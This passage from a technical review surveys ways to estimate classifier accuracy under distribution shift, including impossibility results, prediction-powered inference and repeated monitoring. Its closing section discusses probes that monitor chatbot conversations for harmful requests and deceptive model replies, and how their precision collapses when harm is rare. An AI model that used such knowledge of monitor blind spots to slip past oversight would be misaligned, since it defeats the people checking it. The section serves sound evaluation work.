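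Measured this way, average confidence was off by 32 percentage points, difference of confidences by 31, and ATC by 27 when the detector only had to tell targets from the sea. With five classes, the errors ranged from 31 to 38 points. The estimates were generally too high, most of all when the detector was failing badly. ATC's error was far larger than in most of the image tests, partly because the equal weighting gives severe failures more influence.

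Zang and colleagues attribute the optimism to the difference between the predicted and true class shares. If 20% of messages are abusive and the classifier flags 5.75%, it must be wrong on at least 14.25% of messages, whatever its confidence. Average confidence puts the error in the chat example at only 5.9%. Their method, probabilistic optimal transport, assumes that the pool has the same class shares as the labelled data. It labels every input in the pool, choosing the labels that best fit the classifier's probabilities while matching those shares overall. The estimated error is the average probability that the classifier gave to classes other than the assigned label.

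In the chat example, 2,000 of the 10,000 pool messages must be labelled "abusive". These are the 575 flagged messages, at a cost of 0.2 each, and 1,425 others, at a cost of 0.95 each. The remaining 8,000 are labelled harmless at a cost of 0.05 each. The total cost is about 1,869, so the estimated error is 18.7%. If 20% of the pool is abusive and the abusers use coded spellings, the true error is 22.3%, so this estimate is much closer than 5.9%.

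On the radar data, the method was off by 3.8 points with two classes and 9.5 with five. A version that counts costs above a threshold, much as ATC counts low confidence, was off by 2.2 and 6.2. The test was somewhat favourable to the new method, because Zang and colleagues chose a setting in which they expected the class shares to stay roughly constant. The chat team can't assume this. If only 1% of the pool is abusive and the classifier is working as before, the true error is 5.2%, but the method still estimates 18.7%, because it takes the 20% abusive share from a test split that the team had filled with reported messages.

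## What unlabelled data cannot determine

The optimal-transport method gives the chat team the same estimate whether its classifier is working as before or missing most of the abuse. Other methods can use more information, but what any method can estimate from unlabelled inputs is limited. Garg and colleagues, who developed ATC, stated this limit as a proposition. Without further assumptions, complete knowledge of the source population and of the distribution of target inputs determines a classifier's target accuracy only if that knowledge also determines the probability of each label for each target input.

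### One dataset, several accuracies

Suppose a team records only whether each message contains a certain word, and its classifier flags every message that does. In the source population, half the messages contain the word. Of these, 80% are abusive, and none of the other messages are. The classifier's accuracy is therefore 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 100% = 90%. In the pool, only 20% of messages contain the word.

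Under covariate shift, 80% of the messages with the word are still abusive and none of the others are, so accuracy rises to 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 100% = 96%.

Under label shift, the distribution of messages within each class stays the same. In the source population, every abusive message contains the word, as do one in six harmless messages (10 out of every 60). If a is the abusive share of the pool, then the share containing the word is a + (1 − a)/6. This equals 0.2, so a is 4%. The classifier is right on all of the abusive messages and five-sixths of the harmless ones, so its accuracy falls to 4% + 80% = 84%.

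Under concept shift, the classifier's accuracy can be anywhere from 0 to 1. If a share s of the messages with the word and a share t of the others are abusive, accuracy is 0.2s + 0.8(1 − t), and the unlabelled data do not restrict s or t.

| What happened | Abusive share, messages with the word | Abusive share, other messages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 80% | 0% | 96% |
| Label shift | 20% | 0% | 84% |
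| Concept shift: the word becomes friendly slang and abusers use other words | 0% | 25% | 60% |
| Concept shift: the right label reverses for almost everything | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The labelled data and the pool are identical in all four rows. A larger pool would only make the estimate of the 20% more precise. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a similar result for methods that output a set of possible classes instead of one. Randomising the method does not help either, because without target labels its outputs have the same distribution in every case.

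The pool can sometimes rule out an assumption. If only 10% of its messages contained the word, label shift alone could not explain this, because under label shift at least one message in six would contain the word whatever the class frequencies, but many other explanations would remain.

Garg and colleagues' proof is similar. Suppose two different sets of label probabilities, A and B, both fit everything the team knows. A classifier could give each input where they differ a label that is less likely under A than under B. Its error would be higher under A, but the data are the same either way, so nobody can tell which error is the true one.

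The proof shows that some classifier's accuracy is unknowable, but a particular classifier may be easier to assess. Garg and colleagues give an example with two classes, where the inputs of each class follow a bell curve and only the class proportions change. They state that covariate shift and label shift then imply different errors for every classifier, which is slightly too strong. If the classes are equally common in the source population and the classifier's boundary is halfway between the curves, its error is the same under both assumptions.

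No method of estimating accuracy therefore works for every kind of shift. The methods in earlier sections give definite answers because they assume something about the shift or about the classifiers' mistakes. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) avoids assuming a kind of shift by using two target pools with different, known class frequencies, which are themselves information about the target labels.

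### An upper limit with one unmeasurable term

The theory of domain adaptation, which studies classifiers trained on one population and used on another, separates what a pool can measure from what it cannot. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the target error of any classifier from a fixed family. Leaving out sampling error, it is

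target error ≤ source error + D + λ

D is the largest difference between the source and target populations in how often any two classifiers in the family disagree. It depends only on inputs, so a team can estimate it from its labelled splits and the pool. λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family achieves, so calculating it requires target labels.

The proof uses the triangle inequality, as Schuurmans did. The joint best is the classifier that achieves λ. On the target population, any classifier's error is at most the joint best's error plus the rate at which the two classifiers disagree. This rate is at most D higher than on the source population, where it is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the limit.

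In the word example, the family has four classifiers: flag everything, flag nothing, flag messages with the word, and flag messages without it. The classifier's source error is 10%, and D is 30 points because the share of messages with the word fell from 50% to 20%. These two terms add up to 40% in every row of the table, but λ is 14%, 26%, 50% and 80% respectively. This gives upper limits of 54%, 66%, 90% and 120%, compared with true errors of 4%, 16%, 40% and 100%. A team without target labels knows only the 40%, which is not an upper limit on the error because it leaves out λ.

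Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues expected the labels to differ little between populations in practice. Their example is a spam filter trained on existing users' email and adapted for a new user, which should work if users generally agree on what is spam. A newsletter that one user wants and another considers junk adds to λ.

λ also limits attempts to reduce D. A team can weight its training data to resemble the pool, which makes D smaller. But Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, points out that this can increase λ by any amount, and the team would not notice.

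### Why covariate shift is not enough

λ still matters under covariate shift, where the chance of each label for a given input stays the same. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves this with a construction like the following. Suppose the labelled houses on a street all have odd numbers and gas boilers, and the houses in the pool all have even numbers. Covariate shift requires a house with a given number to have the same label in both populations. No number appears in both, so this requirement is met whether all the even-numbered houses have gas boilers or none do.

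A learning algorithm receives the same data in both cases. Whatever it predicts for the even-numbered houses, its errors in the two cases add up to 100%, so in at least one case it is wrong on at least half of those houses. D cannot be used to detect this if the family consists of classifiers that divide the street at a single point, because D is then close to zero when odd and even numbers are evenly interleaved.

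The example is artificial, but chat messages have the same property, because almost every one is unique. Taken literally, the covariate shift assumption therefore doesn't constrain the labels of new messages. When the chat team weighted its test score by message length, it relied on the stronger assumption that the classifier does equally well in both populations on short messages, and likewise on long ones.

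Weighting can also make a classifier much worse. In another of the paper's examples, with numbers chosen here for illustration, the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The label is positive up to 85, negative from 85 to 95, and positive above 95. The classifier must call every input below some cut-off positive and every input above it negative. Without weighting, the best cut-off is 85, which is wrong only on the top 5% of inputs. The pool contains only inputs above 95, so a classifier trained on weighted data calls all of them positive. The algorithm gets the same data whether or not the labels of these inputs have changed in the target population. If they are still positive, weighting cuts the error from 100% to 0%. If they are now negative, weighting raises it from 0% to 100%.

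The theorems show that covariate shift combined with only a small D, or only a small λ, does not guarantee success. A small D and a small λ together do guarantee it, with or without covariate shift.

More data can help, but the amount needed may be impractical. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) makes strong assumptions about how the two populations are related and assumes that a small family contains a perfect classifier for the target population, yet the number of examples needed still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports that the same lower limit on the number of examples applies if similar inputs tend to have similar labels. However, the 2012 paper also shows that in some settings most of these examples can be unlabelled, and the number of labelled ones is no larger than in ordinary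 learning.

### Algorithms that may decline to answer

An algorithm that cannot always classify correctly could abstain when its prediction is uncertain. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed one version of this in 2020, called PQ learning. The algorithm returns a classifier and a selector, which decides for each input whether to classify it or abstain. The selector may reject only a small share of inputs from the source population, and the classifier may be wrong on only a small share of pool inputs that the selector accepts.

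*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) proposed a coarser version, in which the algorithm accepts or rejects the pool as a whole. If it accepts, its classifier must have low error on the target population. The algorithm must accept if the pool has the same distribution as the training inputs, so it cannot reject every pool.

One of their algorithms calculates the average over the pool of each feature, each product of two features, and so on up to a set number of features, and rejects the pool if any average is too far from its value in the training distribution. Another is for linear classifiers, which divide the inputs with a flat boundary. The training data determine this boundary up to a narrow band of uncertainty, and the algorithm accepts the pool if few of its inputs fall inside the band. Detectron similarly looks for inputs on which classifiers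 that fit the training data can still disagree.

The strongest guarantees assume that one classifier in the family is correct on both populations. If none is, the guaranteed error includes λ, which Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proved no algorithm of this kind can avoid. Being able to refuse protects against unfamiliar inputs but not against concept shift. For example, if a word changes its meaning but not its frequency, the pool still matches the source population, so the algorithm has to accept the pool.

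There are also limits on computing time. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) showed in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* how to turn any algorithm that judges whole pools, and works for every training distribution, into one that judges single inputs. Each time the original algorithm rejects, it has found a difference between the pool and the training data, and the conversion uses these differences to divide the inputs into regions. The selector rejects inputs in regions that contain almost only pool inputs. Regions that contain almost only training inputs hardly matter, because few pool inputs fall there. In the remaining regions, the original algorithm accepts and supplies a classifier.

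Because of this equivalence, judging whole pools is as hard as judging single inputs, which researchers already believed to be infeasible in general, even for linear classifiers. The problem can become feasible under assumptions about the training distribution. It also becomes feasible for linear classifiers if the algorithm can query the labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the pool.

Assumptions about the training distribution do not always help. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (November 2026) gives a hardness result for both kinds of algorithm when the training inputs follow a bell curve in every direction. The result covers algorithms that work from estimated averages of the data, as many common ones do. For some families of classifiers, these algorithms need either extremely precise averages or a number of averages that grows exponentially with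 a power of the number of features.

Stavropoulos's paper, also from November 2026, improves the guarantee itself. For each classifier in the family, the paper takes its rate of disagreement with the team's classifier on the target population and subtracts its source error. The largest result, plus λ, is an upper limit on the target error. In the word example, the largest result comes from the rule that flags everything, which disagrees with the team's classifier on 80% of the pool and has a source error of 60%. The limit is therefore 20% + λ, instead of 40% + λ. In the last row of the table, the limit is 100%, which equals the true error. The limit still includes λ, which Stavropoulos notes generally cannot be estimated without target labels.

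### Whether real shifts are milder

These results describe the worst case, and real shifts may be easier to handle. Even the paper on impossibility theorems says that domain adaptation clearly works in practice, and attributes this to some similarity between the populations. The experiments in earlier sections support this view, since ATC and the accuracy lines worked well on several natural shifts.

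Real shifts may also have a structure that a method can use without assuming pure covariate or label shift. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) assumes that the labels and a few features change together, while the distribution of the other features given those stays the same. In the paper's example, a company predicts which customers will leave. Two years later, the share leaving has risen in some states and fallen in others, but within each state the customers who leave have the same distribution of ages and wages as before, and so do those who stay. If the two groups' distributions differ enough, the company can use its current customers' ages and wages to work out how the share leaving has changed in each state. On real shifts, the method cut the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard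 approaches.

However, most of the benchmarks keep the labelling rule fixed, because a photograph of a dog shows a dog in both datasets. They therefore contain little concept shift, under which unlabelled data cannot bound accuracy. They also provide little evidence about chat moderation, where the platform can rewrite its rules and abusers try to evade the classifier. Even with a fixed labelling rule, ATC was much less accurate on new subtypes of animals.

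A good record on past shifts is evidence about the next shift only if the next one is similar to them, and the inputs alone cannot show whether it is. The chat team can learn more from other sources, for example by checking whether the moderation rules have changed or whether users are sharing tips on avoiding the filter.

### Pools that miss whole groups

So far this section has assumed that the pool is a fair sample of the target population, but often it is not. The chat team might take its pool from the website's logs, while messages from the phone app go to a different system. Suppose the app carries 20% of the traffic and the team knows that the classifier's accuracy on the pool is exactly 94%. The classifier's accuracy on all messages could be anything from 0.8 × 94% = 75.2%, if the classifier is always wrong on app messages, to 95.2%, if it is always right on them.

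If the pool and the labelled splits leave out the same group, comparing them will not reveal the omission, whether the team uses a domain classifier or any other test for shift. To check whether each group has its proper share of the pool, the team needs a count from outside it, such as the number of messages the platform delivered, broken down by device, language and country. This check works only for groups that were counted separately.

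### Logs of filtered or reported messages

A log that looks complete may contain only what an earlier system let through. Suppose a platform has a keyword filter that deletes obvious abuse before it reaches the log. The log then represents the target population for a classifier that will run behind the filter, but not for one that will replace it, because the replacement will also receive the obvious abuse.

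Logs of reported messages have a different bias, because users report some kinds of abuse much more often than others. The target of an insult may well report it, but in a private group that exchanges stolen passwords nobody has a reason to. Suppose there are 50 messages of each kind, and users report half of the insults and 2% of the password messages. The log will contain about 25 insults and one password message. If the classifier catches 90% of the insults and 30% of the password messages, it catches 60% of all these messages but about 88% of the reported ones. Labelling every message in the log would not correct this bias.

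### Labels that exist only for flagged items

The most common labels in a running system come from people who review what the classifier flags. Suppose moderators check all 575 messages flagged in the chat team's pool and find that 80 are abusive. The team knows that the classifier's precision on the pool is 13.9%, but it knows almost nothing about the catch rate, because nobody has read the other 9,425 messages. If 20 of them are abusive, the classifier caught 80% of the abusive messages, but if 1,920 are, it caught 4%.

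Validations usually report only precision, and when it is high, missed cases are easy to overlook. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines a language model that labels job postings as remote or not, for a study of pay. Someone who read a sample of the postings marked as remote would have found nearly all of the labels correct and might have stopped checking. But the study's results depend on how many remote postings the model missed, and which ones.

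The same problem arises wherever a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan, and a court finds out whether a defendant will commit an offence before trial only if a judge releases him. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out a further difficulty. The judge may have noticed things that the records leave out, so released defendants can differ from detained ones with identical records. In that case the data give only a range of possible results, and the paper derives such ranges for certain measures of error. It gives a single estimate under two assumptions:

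- Among cases with the same recorded features, whether a case has a label does not depend on what the label would be.
- Every kind of case has a chance of getting a label, and this chance never falls too close to zero.

*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) considers medical data in which people from wealthier areas are more likely to have a label, because they find it easier to attend appointments. It estimates each person's chance of having a label from the recorded features, and weights the labelled people by the inverse of that chance. This can correct for unequal chances, but not for a chance of zero. For example, if moderators read only flagged messages, unflagged ones have no chance of being labelled.

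The remedy is to review some unflagged items as well. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a content-checking system in which reviewers label most of the items that the system escalates and audit some of those it passes automatically. The system records each item's chance of being audited and weights the result by the inverse of that chance. If the chat team audited a random 1% of its unflagged messages, about 94, and found one abusive message, that message would count as 100. The estimated catch rate would then be 80/180, or 44%. It would be 100% if the audit found no abusive messages and 29% if it found two, so an audit this small gives only a rough estimate.

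### Rare kinds of input

Even a perfectly random pool can miss something important. Suppose one message in 10,000 is a credible threat of violence. The chance that a random pool of 10,000 messages contains none is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

If about one message in 10,000 is a threat, the pool must contain about 30,000 messages to have a 95% chance of including at least one. To measure the classifier's catch rate on these threats, the team would want at least 100 of them, so it would need a pool of about a million messages and some way of finding the threats in it.

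Suppose a team reads n random messages and finds no threats. If the true frequency of threats is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once p is more than about 3/n. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the frequency is below about 3/n. For 10,000 messages the limit is 3 in 10,000, which still allows 3,000 threats a day on a platform with ten million messages a day. The team can only set this limit by reading all n messages, so a large unlabelled pool doesn't provide one.

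Many rare kinds of message can together make up a noticeable share of traffic. If 1,000 kinds each have a frequency of 1 in 10,000, they account for 10% of all messages. A pool of 10,000 messages will miss about 368 of these kinds, or 3.7% of the traffic. I. J. Good published a way to estimate this share in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The team counts the kinds that appear exactly once in the pool and divides by the number of messages in the pool. Here about 368 kinds would appear exactly once, which also gives 3.7%. The team can use this method to estimate how much traffic the pool misses, but not whether the classifier handles that traffic correctly.

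All these calculations assume the messages are independent. If the threats come from a few users who each send dozens, a random sample of users is more likely to miss them all than a random sample of the same number of messages.

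## Adding a small random sample of labels, 2022–2026

In a random sample of 100 messages from the chat team's pool, labellers would find about one abusive message if 1% of the traffic is abusive, and about 20 if 20% is. The team could not tell these two cases apart without labels. This check works under any kind of shift, because the labels come from the pool itself.

Precise estimates require many more labels. If the classifier is wrong on 15% of the pool, 500 random labels give its error rate with a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points, and halving that margin takes 2,000 labels. Since 2022, researchers have found ways to use unlabelled messages to get more precise estimates from the same number of labels, and to repeat the check every week without accumulating false alarms.

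### Correcting a biased judge

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combined a small labelled sample with a program's predictions for the whole pool. Such a program is called a judge, and is often a language model that grades another system's output. Suppose the chat team has a pool of 100,000 messages. A language model reads each message with the classifier's decision and marks 9% of the decisions as wrong. People then check the decisions on 500 messages drawn at random from the pool.

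| | People find an error | People find no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reports an error | 41 | 5 | 46 |
| Judge reports no error | 35 | 419 | 454 |
| Total | 76 | 424 | 500 |

The judge missed 35 errors and wrongly reported five, so its count on the sample was 30 too low, or 6 percentage points. Adding 6 points to its 9% for the pool gives an error rate of 15%. The general formula is

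estimate = judge's rate on the pool + (people's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

Over many random samples, the judge's rate on the sample averages out to its rate on the pool, so those two terms cancel and leave the rate that people would find if they checked every message. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the judge is. If the judge never reported an error, both terms would be zero, and the estimate would be the 15.2% that people found on the sample.

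A good judge narrows the margin of error, which is

1.96 × √(variance of the difference/n + variance of the judge's answers/N)

for n labelled messages and N in the pool. The difference between people's answer and the judge's is 1 for the 35 missed errors, −1 for the five false reports and 0 for the other 460 messages, so its variance is 0.076. People's answers have a variance of 0.129. With 100,000 pool messages the second term hardly matters, and the margin is 2.4 points instead of 3.1. Without the judge, the team would need about 840 labels to do as well.

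Survey statisticians had long used this estimator for averages. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, and tested it on scientific datasets. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 labelled images with a computer-vision model's predictions and 449 without. Across six such problems, the predictions reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 60%. When they treated the predictions as correct labels, the resulting interval missed the true value every time.

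The correction also worked with a badly biased language model. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, used 568 conversations between users and AI assistants. Experts had marked about 52.5% of them as unsafe, while the language model marked 65.5%. Across 1,000 separate draws of 100 expert labels, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should.

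### What a judge is worth

With the plain correction, a useless judge does harm. If the judge tossed a coin for every message, the chat team's margin would grow to 5.4 points. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this with a weight λ:

estimate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the pool − judge's rate on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the plain correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The bracket averages zero over random samples, so the estimate is unbiased for any weight chosen in advance. The weight with the smallest margin is

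λ = covariance of people's and judge's answers / ((1 + n/N) × variance of the judge's answers)

The best weight for the chat team's judge is 0.81. A judge that guesses at random has a best weight of 0. A judge that always gave the opposite of the right answer would have a best weight close to −1 and would be as useful as a perfect one.

The team has to estimate the weight from its 500 labels. In large samples, the result is at least as precise as an estimate from the labels alone. But with few labels, estimating the weight adds error, as Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*.

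Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed that, with a large pool, the share of labels saved is about the squared correlation between the judge's answers and the truth. This predicts the saving before anyone labels the full sample. In the example the correlation is 0.66 and its square is 0.43. The estimate with the best weight is as precise as one from about 870 labels alone, a saving of 43%. The plain correction is as precise as about 840 labels alone and saves 40%. For yes-or-no answers in large samples, no other way of using the judge's verdicts is more precise than the best weight, so saving more labels requires a better judge.

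High accuracy does not guarantee a large saving. The judge in the example is correct on 92% of the messages, but one that never reported an error would be correct on 85% and save nothing. The saving also shrinks when the class is rare. Suppose the team uses its own classifier as the judge to estimate what share of its traffic is abusive. If the classifier catches 80% of abusive messages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the saving is 56% when a fifth of the messages are abusive, but only 10% when 1% are.

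If the pool is not much larger than the labelled sample, the saving is the squared correlation times N/(n + N), where n is the number of labelled items and N is the number of others. Merad and colleagues simulated a judge with a correlation of 0.9, 500 labelled items and 1,000 others. The formula gives a saving of 54%, which makes the 500 labels worth about 1,090 labels, and the simulation gave roughly 1,100. With an unlimited pool, they would be worth about 2,600.

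A team comparing two classifiers on the same messages needs a judge whose scores show which one did better. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applied the rule to machine translation, where the saving in human annotation depends on the correlation between the difference in the judge's scores for two systems and the difference in people's scores. A judge can do well on ordinary tests of agreement because its scores reflect which sentences are hard for every system, and still be of little use for comparing two of them.

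### Sampling by groups

The team can also use the judge to choose which messages people label. In the example, a random sample of 500 might by chance contain 60 messages on which the judge reports an error, instead of the 45 expected from its 9% rate. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the pool into groups, called strata, and drawing a fixed number from each.

Suppose people label 45 of the messages on which the judge reports an error and 455 of the others, and find errors at the same rates as before (89% and 7.7%). The team weights the two rates by the groups' shares of the pool, 9% and 91%, and again gets 15%. The margin is 2.4 points, the same as with the best weight. Adding the correction would change nothing, because the judge gives every message within a group the same answer.

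Liu and colleagues found much the same with judges that give finer scores. They used three datasets of human preferences between AI responses, and 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had checked against the cited evidence. After they divided each dataset into ten groups by score and labelled a quarter of the items, the best correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.0% to 5.3%. The correction helped more when the groups were coarser.

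Groups can also be based on topics where the judge is more or less reliable. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge that can easily check an answer about the capital of France but is less reliable on one about the best way to cook a hamburger. Its method estimates a separate weight λ for each group, so the judge counts for more where it is reliable, and then combines the group estimates in proportion to each group's share of the pool.

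A team may sample some groups more heavily than others, as long as it weights each group by its share of the pool in the final average. Sampling more heavily from groups that are large or in which people's answers vary most makes the best use of labels. Liu and colleagues found that this brought larger gains than the correction did on some datasets. It increased the error on others, where people's answers varied a lot even though the scores were confident.

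### Labelling where the judge is unsure

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, go further and give each message its own chance of a label, which is higher where the judge is less certain. If a message has a chance π of a label, the method counts the gap between people's answer and the judge's 1/π times:

estimate = average over the pool of [judge's answer + (people's answer − judge's answer)/π if labelled]

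Inverse weighting keeps the estimate unbiased, as in an audit of unflagged messages. In experiments on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, the method could save over 80% of the labels that a standard analysis needs.

The gain depends on how strongly the sampling favours uncertain messages. Suppose the judge is wrong on 40% of the 10,000 messages it is unsure about and on 1% of the other 90,000. With 500 labels spread evenly, the margin is 1.9 points. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) derives the best sampling probabilities, which for yes-or-no answers are proportional to the square root of the chance of a mistake. With these probabilities, people label about 206 of the uncertain messages and 294 of the others, and the margin falls to 1.4 points, as good as 1,000 evenly spread labels.

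For classification, Zrnic and Candès propose labelling each item with a probability directly proportional to the chance that the classifier got it wrong. In this example, 408 labels would go to the uncertain messages, and the margin would again be 1.9 points. Each of the few mistakes that people found among the other messages would count almost 1,000 times.

The judge's confident mistakes are the main danger. Suppose the pool contains 1,000 messages with coded abuse that the judge confidently treats as harmless, and each has a 0.1% chance of being labelled. There is a 37% chance that people label none of them. The estimate is then one percentage point too low, and people can't tell from the sample. If people label one, it counts as 1,000 messages. A more robust version of the method mixes in some even sampling to limit this effect. In Liu and colleagues' tests, their adaptation of it beat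 even sampling for 18 of the 19 question-answering systems, but beat the simple stratified average for only four.

Another approach is to label a small pilot sample first and use it to decide where the remaining labels should go. For the question-answering systems, a cautious version reduced the error in 17 of 19 cases compared with deciding from the judge's scores alone, but it helped in only one of eight set-ups with the preference data. Pooling all the labels can bias the result, because the pilot answers influence which items are labelled next. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within score groups and a plain weighted average of people's labels.

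When several judges are available at different prices, the method by Brawand and colleagues selects which to pay for on each message and whether to ask a person. It can give narrower intervals than any single judge, but the gain varied with the prices and the judges' mistakes. Learning how to choose requires a separate set of fully labelled messages, which the researchers did not count in the budget.

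### Catch rate, false alarm rate and area under the curve

The error rate is an average over all messages, but the catch rate is a ratio, and the team must also estimate its denominator, the number of abusive messages. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* extends the method to such measures. It calculates the measure three times: with people's labels on the sample, with the judge's labels on the sample, and with the judge's labels on all the messages.

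Suppose the chat classifier's catch rate on the sample is 60% by people's labels. By the judge's labels, it is 70% on the sample and 66% on all the messages, so the sample was somewhat easier than the full set. With a weight of 0.5 on this 4-point difference, the corrected catch rate is 60 + 0.5 × (66 − 70) = 58%. The same procedure gives the false alarm rate and the area under the curve, which is the chance that the classifier scores a random abusive message higher than a random harmless one.

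In large samples, an estimate with the best weight is at least as precise as one from the labels alone. It reaches the best possible precision only if the judge gives the exact probability of each label, which the paper calls unrealistic. Older statistical methods can be more precise, but they need a new derivation for each measure and a good model of how labels depend on inputs.

### Repeating the check over time

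Traffic keeps changing, so a team will want to repeat the check. If weekly checks are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) solved this problem with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at the same time with a chosen probability, no matter how often anyone looks. Their monitor tracks the classifier's average error since it went into use:

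1. It calculates an upper bound on the classifier's original error by adding √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the error on n labelled source examples, where δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails.
2. After each new batch of labels, it calculates a lower bound on the average error so far, from a confidence sequence.
3. It raises an alarm if the lower bound is above the upper bound by more than a tolerance the team has set.

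The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the risks accepted in the first two steps, no matter how the traffic changes.

The monitor can be slow to react. Suppose the chat classifier's error is 8% on 1,000 test messages, the tolerance is 3 points and δ is 2.5%. The first step adds 4.3 points, so the lower bound must exceed 15.3%. If the error stays at 8% for 20 weeks and then jumps to 20%, the average takes another 32 weeks to pass 15.3%, even if the team measures every week's error perfectly. With 10,000 test messages, the threshold falls to 12.4% and the delay to 12 weeks.

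Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add a batch of unlabelled inputs at each step. A judge labels them, and the human labels from the same step correct its bias. The estimates then vary less from step to step, so the lower bound is tighter and the alarm goes off sooner. The limit on false alarms still holds for any judge, provided that each step's weight depends only on data from earlier steps.

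The classifier can even be used to judge its own predictions. This doesn't help with counting wrong predictions, because the classifier's labels would always match its predictions, but it can help if the measure of error uses the classifier's probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on image classification, on a language model judged by another language model, and on a system that reconstructs distorted telecommunications signals. The method monitored the error more accurately and raised alarms sooner than methods that used only labelled or only unlabelled data.

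### Conditions for a valid interval

All these guarantees require people to label items drawn from the pool with known, nonzero probabilities. Suppose the chat team instead reuses 500 messages from its old test split, on which the judge flags 38 errors and people find 40. The judge missed six errors and wrongly flagged four, so the correction is only 0.4 points. The team would report an error rate of 9.4% with a margin of 1.3 points, when the true rate is 15%. The interval is narrower than the valid one because the judge makes fewer mistakes on familiar messages.

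Angelopoulos and colleagues have versions for labels from another population, but these again require assumptions about the shift. One handles covariate shift if the importance weights are known. Another handles label shift using the confusion matrix, as in the method by Lipton and colleagues. Angelopoulos and colleagues used this second version to count plankton in images from 2014 with labels from 2013.

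The method is valid only if the judge is also independent of the labelled sample, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses. If the team tunes the judge's instructions on the 500 labelled messages, the judge will overfit to them and the correction will be too small, so the team should tune on some labels and correct with others.

Very small samples give unreliable intervals. Merad and colleagues put the minimum for the usual formula at about 50 labels, or 50 in each group for stratified samples. Even 50 may be too few when the judge's mistakes are rare. Suppose the true error rate is 3% and the judge reports 2%, because it misses an error in one message out of 100. A random sample of 50 labels has a 61% chance of including none of those misses. In that case, the formula gives an error rate of 2% with a margin of only 0.1 points.

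For small samples, Merad and colleagues offer bootstrap confidence intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the labelled data. The bootstrap would also fail here, because every resample of a sample with no mistakes has no mistakes. If the judge misses no errors in 50 random messages, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses errors in fewer than about 6% of messages.

The formulas also treat people's answers as correct, so a faulty guideline biases the result as much as it biases the labels. If the pool leaves out messages from the phone app, even a perfect sample of it gives a precise error rate only for the website.

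## Classifiers that monitor language models: test splits against real traffic, 2025–2026

Companies that offer chatbots and AI agents run classifiers on the conversations. Some flag users who want help with something harmful, such as breaking into a computer system, and others flag replies in which the language model deceives its user. Developers of these monitors face a harder version of the chat team's problem. Harmful requests may be much rarer than one message in 100, so developers find few real ones and have to write or generate most of their positive examples. The labelled splits are then largely synthetic, while the unlabelled pool is real traffic.

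Many monitors are probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's activations as input. Activations are the long list of numbers the model calculates for each token (a word or part of a word) at each of its layers. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products to score each token, and averages the scores. This adds very little to the cost of running the language model, which has to calculate the activations anyway. Checking every conversation with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

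### Precision when harm is rare

Suppose a probe catches 90% of harmful messages and has a false alarm rate of 1%. On a balanced test split with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, it flags 900 harmful messages and 10 harmless ones, so its precision is 99%. In real traffic, perhaps one message in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million messages, the probe flags 90 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so its precision is 0.9%. A reviewer would have to read about 112 flagged messages for each harmful one. For half of the flagged messages to be harmful, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009%.

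Researchers often report a probe's area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on how common harm is and so hides this problem. If the scores of harmful and harmless messages follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an area of 0.98 catches 72% of harmful messages at a false alarm rate of 1%, but only 35% at a rate of 0.05%.

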